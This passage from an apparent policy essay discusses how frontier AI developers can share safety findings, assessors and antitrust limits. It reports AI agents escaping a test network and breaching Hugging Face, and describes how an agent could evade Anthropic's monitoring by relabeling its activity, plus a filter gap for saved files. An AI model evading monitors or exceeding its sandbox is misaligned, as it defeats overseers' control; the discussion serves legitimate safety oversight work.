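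In October 2026 the White House and several leading companies released a voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes as a path towards self-regulation. Such informal government support may make prosecution less likely, but it doesn't exempt the companies from competition law. The Supreme Court ruled in 1940 that oil companies could not defend a price-fixing scheme by showing that officials had known about it and tacitly approved.

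The most serious objection to the authority is that it could shut out smaller developers and those that release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Ferguson's warning about barriers to entry applies to private standards as well as regulation. If certification cost $10 million per model, that would be less than 0.1% of the research budget of a company like OpenAI but half the budget of a start-up that spends $20 million a year. Even if joining were voluntary, it could be necessary in practice if insurers and large customers insisted on certified models.

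Open-weight developers could find some standards impossible to meet. A standard might require companies to monitor how people use a model and to withdraw it if it proves dangerous. Anthropic can do this with Claude because users reach it through Anthropic's own systems, but an open-weight developer cannot once people have copied the model. All three founders of the planned authority keep the weights of their most capable models private, so they could easily comply with such a rule, which could exclude a whole group of competitors.

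The rule might still be justified. Users can cheaply remove an open-weight model's training to refuse dangerous requests, and the developer can't add an outside filter afterwards. An authority that ignored this would treat unequal risks as equal. A fairer standard would test how much a model helps someone make a weapon after a determined user has tried to remove its safeguards. A small open-weight model with little dangerous knowledge could pass this test, while a powerful one might fail for good reason.

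The authority could also exempt models below a certain capability level, charge fees according to a developer's size and let rejected developers appeal to someone outside the industry. Start-ups and open-weight developers would also need a say in writing the tests, or the founders could tailor the tests to their own products, as the steel companies did when they voted down plastic conduit.

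## How to share safety work while protecting trade secrets

A developer can often share what it learned without revealing how it learned it. For example, if an agent escaped from a test network through a server used to download software, a one-sentence description is enough for a rival to check its own server. The rival doesn't need the logs, which might show how the developer trains its agents. Protecting trade secrets therefore mostly means deciding how much detail to send, who should receive it and what they may do with it.

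### What to share

The table lists items roughly from easiest to hardest to share. The ratings are judgements, and a company would have to make its own for each case.

| Item | Value to a rival's safety | Leakage | What to send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | High if the rival has the same flaw | Low | The flaw, a way to test for it and a temporary fix |
| Incident reports | High for serious incidents | Low to moderate | What happened and which safeguard failed, without full logs |
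| Test methods | High | Low to moderate | Working test code, with some questions held back |
| Safeguard data | Moderate to high | Low to moderate | Artificial examples instead of customers' messages |
| Test results | Moderate | Moderate before a model's release, low afterwards | Pass or fail, or a broad range |
| Training methods | High if they work on other models | Often high | The idea and the evidence that it works |
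| Model access | High | High for unreleased models | Supervised use of the model, without its weights |

Test results reveal more about an unreleased model than they seem to. If a developer reports that its current model solves 50% of a set of hacking tasks and its next model solves 84%, rivals learn roughly how big an improvement to expect. The developer could instead say only that the next model has passed the level at which the company restricts access. Rivals would get the same warning but learn much less about the product.

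Test methods are worth exchanging because, in Anthropic's words (quoted by VentureBeat), "no single research team can explore the full space" of useful test scenarios. A firm that shares a test should hold back some questions so that it can later check whether a model has become safer or has only learned the shared questions.

Training methods are the hardest to separate into what can be shared and what must stay secret, since a rival may need the details to make a method work. Letting someone check them for faults is easier. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) cites an argument from Apollo Research that the tasks used to train a model are sensitive mainly in bulk. An inspector could therefore read a random sample and look for tasks that reward cheating, without learning enough to copy the whole training programme.

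### Choosing a channel

| Channel | What it protects | What it costs in usefulness | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open publication | Only what the company removes beforehand | Attackers can read it, so it has to omit weaknesses that still work | Nobody else can reproduce the results |
| Members' forum | Details stay among companies that accept the same rules | Non-members get no warning | Some members only receive, or the channel fills with trivial items |
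| Two-party agreement | Each company knows exactly who has its information | Everyone else remains exposed | Exchanges stop once one side has what it wanted |
| Neutral body that pools data or money | Members never see one another's raw data | Answers take longer, and the body needs its own experts | Companies send old or incomplete data |
| Outside assessor | Rivals see findings but not the systems behind them | Readers can't check the evidence or copy the method | Redactions remove the reasons for the conclusions |

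Firms should publish their safety work openly unless it would help an attacker or give away a valuable method. Open publication reaches small companies as well as large ones, and it raises few antitrust problems because no group of competitors keeps the information to itself.

A forum is a good place to share warnings that are too dangerous to publish. In its May brief, the Frontier Model Forum warns that a vague mandate can leave members with too much low-value information, while a particular warning never reaches the people who need it because nobody is assigned to receive it. Each member should therefore name a contact for each kind of risk. The Forum also advises against schemes in which sharing a near miss creates a legal duty to report it, because companies would then share less.

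Two-party agreements allow more detail, but they multiply quickly. The Forum's six members would need 15 separate contracts to cover every pair.

A neutral body is most useful when the companies need an answer that depends on all their data. One example is detecting a foreign developer that copies several companies' models through accounts under false names. Each company could scramble the payment details of its suspicious accounts with the same secret key and send the results to the body. The body would look for matches and tell each company only which of its own accounts also appeared on another company's list. No company would see another's customers, but the scheme would miss a copier who used different payment details with each company.

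An assessor can also work with several rivals at once. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. According to Charnock and colleagues, the four companies let METR publish without their approval, although the report doesn't mark every place where METR removed supporting context. An assessor like this can recognise a problem that two companies share without telling either one how the other works. But holding several companies' secrets also makes it a tempting target for spies.

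### Setting limits

Whatever the channel, the sender can attach conditions.

| Limit | What it protects | What it costs in usefulness | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose restriction | Keeps safety work out of the recipient's products | Engineers have to set aside ideas they could use | A rival's product soon improves in a suspiciously similar way |
| Separate staff | Keeps secrets from people who build competing models | The people who know the model best can't help to fix it | Staff move from the receiving team to a product team |
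| Removal of identifying detail | Hides customers, unreleased models and sometimes the sender | Recipients can't tell how far a finding applies to them | Recipients guess the source, or keep asking for the missing facts |
| Delay | Gives the sender time to fix a flaw or release a product | The warning may come too late | A rival has the same accident in the meantime |
| Access through an interface, without weights | Stops testers from copying the model | Rules out many tests of the model's internal workings | Testers list important questions they couldn't answer |
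| Reciprocity | Discourages taking without giving | Excludes companies with little to offer, which may need help most | Members send trivial items to meet their quota |
| Exit terms | Let a company leave if others break the rules | Partners can't rely on it to stay | A company withdraws just before bad findings come out |

A purpose restriction is weak protection on its own. For example, the Forum's rules let recipients use shared information to create artificial training data that fixes known safety gaps. A model trained on that data might also become more pleasant to use, and nobody could say exactly where the permitted use ended.

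Charnock and colleagues describe several stronger controls from other fields that limit what people can take away. Companies planning a merger compare sensitive information in a "clean room", which records who looks at what and lets nobody remove anything. In patent cases, experts read the other side's source code on a secured computer at that side's lawyers' offices and can't keep a copy. Developers could use similar rooms to let a neutral expert examine a training method, but this process would be far too slow for an urgent warning.

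None of this stops people from remembering what they saw. American law makes certain senior bank examiners wait one year before working for a bank they supervised, and AI assessors could agree to a similar wait before joining a competitor of the company they assessed. Charnock and colleagues point out that assessors under strict terms might leak less than the company's own employees, who may be free to join a rival immediately. But a long wait would make it harder to recruit assessors, and few people have the right skills.

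The exit terms of a sharing agreement need to cover material that a company has already sent. The recipient can delete files and stop using test data, but it should keep any repair it has made, because undoing a repair over a commercial dispute could reopen a dangerous flaw.

### Assessors inside the companies

Embedded assessors work inside a developer's offices and use some of its internal systems. METR carried out the first such assessment in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks trying to defeat the monitoring of agents at Anthropic. The monitoring covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so an agent could avoid it by changing one setting to relabel its activity. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure. Rivals can now use METR's description to check whether their own monitors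 rely on a label that an agent can change, and the description reveals almost nothing about how Anthropic builds models.

METR and Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI, investigating how its agents had behaved in the Hugging Face breach. They had less freedom there because they couldn't question the model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the work.

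In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a deeper arrangement with METR. It says Anthropic can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or reveal commercial secrets, such as details of computing power and training. METR's staff can see this material and publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR employees have company equipment and desks, and that Anthropic can require some redactions.

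OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and involved four organisations. The table compares the terms for two of them with METR's terms at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and time | Six people, ongoing | Six people for four months | A team for six weeks from early December |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, versions saved during training, training data and monitoring systems | A handful of models, their written reasoning and selected alignment tests |
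| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Two public reports | One public report, with no results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove certain sensitive information | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can ask to remove intellectual property and other non-public information |

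METR will also study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, choosing its own priorities within that run. The fourth organisation, Goodfire, will examine what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, but welcomes all four agreements because OpenAI signed them voluntarily.

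The OpenAI agreements fall short of the "employee-like access" that Altman promised in September. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complains that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

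Apollo's agreement also has an unusual rule that Apollo can't publish something an OpenAI employee said unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours and accidental disclosures, but it lets the company block publication of an employee's warning that Apollo can't prove another way. Apollo can still report that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions.

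The ban on publishing results about internal models is probably the most damaging limit in Transluce's agreement. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were internal models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished version of a model could not have caught that incident, which began much earlier in development. Transluce will give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has authority over the company, but other developers won't see them.

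A developer's power to redact an outside review matters more as the reviewer gets more access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms that let Anthropic veto the review or remove anything from it. Anthropic removed nothing, but it made heavy cuts to METR's November study of AI-assisted research, where it could redact only non-public information. The heavier cuts aren't necessarily a sign of bad faith, since the earlier review drew only on a risk report and so could reveal few secrets.

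Assessors with good access will nearly always face redactions, so their right to describe what is missing is especially valuable. In the November study, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know how much they still have to take on METR's word.

### A worked case: one weakness, three developers

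Suppose developer A sells an agent that can save files. Its misuse filter reads the customer's messages and the agent's replies, but not the files. One of A's testers gets the agent to save a spreadsheet containing instructions for growing a dangerous virus, and the filter doesn't react. Rivals B and C sell similar agents and probably have the same gap. A finds no sign in its records that anyone has exploited the gap.

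By Monday afternoon, A has stopped its agent from saving files in any conversation about dangerous microbes. This annoys some legitimate biologists, but it closes the gap. A then warns the people responsible for misuse safeguards at B and C through the members' forum, using a form that its lawyers approved months earlier. The warning includes a test in which B and C each add a nonsense phrase to their filter's list of forbidden content, ask their agent to save the phrase in a file, and see whether the filter flags it. They can check for the gap this way within an hour, without handling anything dangerous.

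| Stage | What goes out | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|
| First day | The gap, its seriousness, the harmless test, the temporary fix and a contact | The safeguard teams at B and C |
| First month | 300 artificial examples of disguised requests, an outline of the permanent repair, and whether each company has fixed the gap | The same teams, and an outside assessor |
| Published version, after about 90 days | The general weakness, how to test for it, what repaired it and how long it lasted | Everyone |
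| Never | The virus instructions, the filter's code and settings, customers' conversations, training details, and unreleased models' results or release dates | Nobody outside A, except an assessor who needs to see some of it on A's premises |

During the month, C reports that its filter already reads files. B confirms that it has the gap and starts repairing it. Each company decides for itself whether to suspend its agent, because an agreement to suspend them together would raise much harder legal questions. The assessor visits A and B separately, tests each repair with realistic dangerous requests, and tells each company only whether its own repair held.

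A has to set the publication date at the start. Without one, B could put off an expensive repair indefinitely. If B needs longer, A might allow another 30 days and then publish the general lesson without the examples. In the published version, A states that the weakness affected more than one developer, but names B only if B agrees.

If B doesn't reply, A should contact someone more senior before the end of the first day. B's sales staff might tell a hospital that A's agent is unsafe, which would show that the warning had left the safeguard team. The artificial examples might also appear on a public website, so A can word a few of them differently in each copy and trace a leak to its recipient.

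A makes B's agent safer and gives up very little. B saves some engineering time and learns roughly where A's filter sits. Under the sharing condition described earlier, A should gain much more than it loses, because a biological attack carried out with B's agent would hurt A's business too.

### Do safe channels carry only what matters least?

A critic could fairly say that this case is too easy, because the weakness was in a filter, which has little to do with how A makes its models capable. The most important question in alignment is why a model trained in a certain way becomes deceptive or reckless, and a useful answer may reveal a lot about the training. The critic would argue that companies will therefore hold back more of their work when it matters more. Anthropic's redactions and OpenAI's ban on results from internal models fit this pattern.

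The objection is mistaken because a safety finding can be important without being commercially valuable. The gap in A's filter could have led to many deaths, but a description of it would be almost useless to a product team. The same is true of the label that let agents avoid Anthropic's monitor.

Conclusions can also be important without the evidence behind them. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Any competitor with a similar model now has a reason to recheck that model against its own threshold.

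For training methods, the critic is largely right. Suppose A discovers a change to its training that halves the rate at which its models lie. An assessor can confirm the improvement, but B's models will lie as often as before until B finds a similar method. A could publish the idea and keep the details secret, which might save B some months of searching. A could also publish everything after a year, when the method had lost most of its commercial value, but by then it might not work on newer models.

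An assessor that had examined both companies could perhaps arrange a sale. It could tell B that a remedy existed and ask A to name a price, which a government or donor might help to pay. But the assessor's contract with A would have to let it reveal that the remedy existed, and A might refuse even that if it considered the remedy a real competitive advantage.
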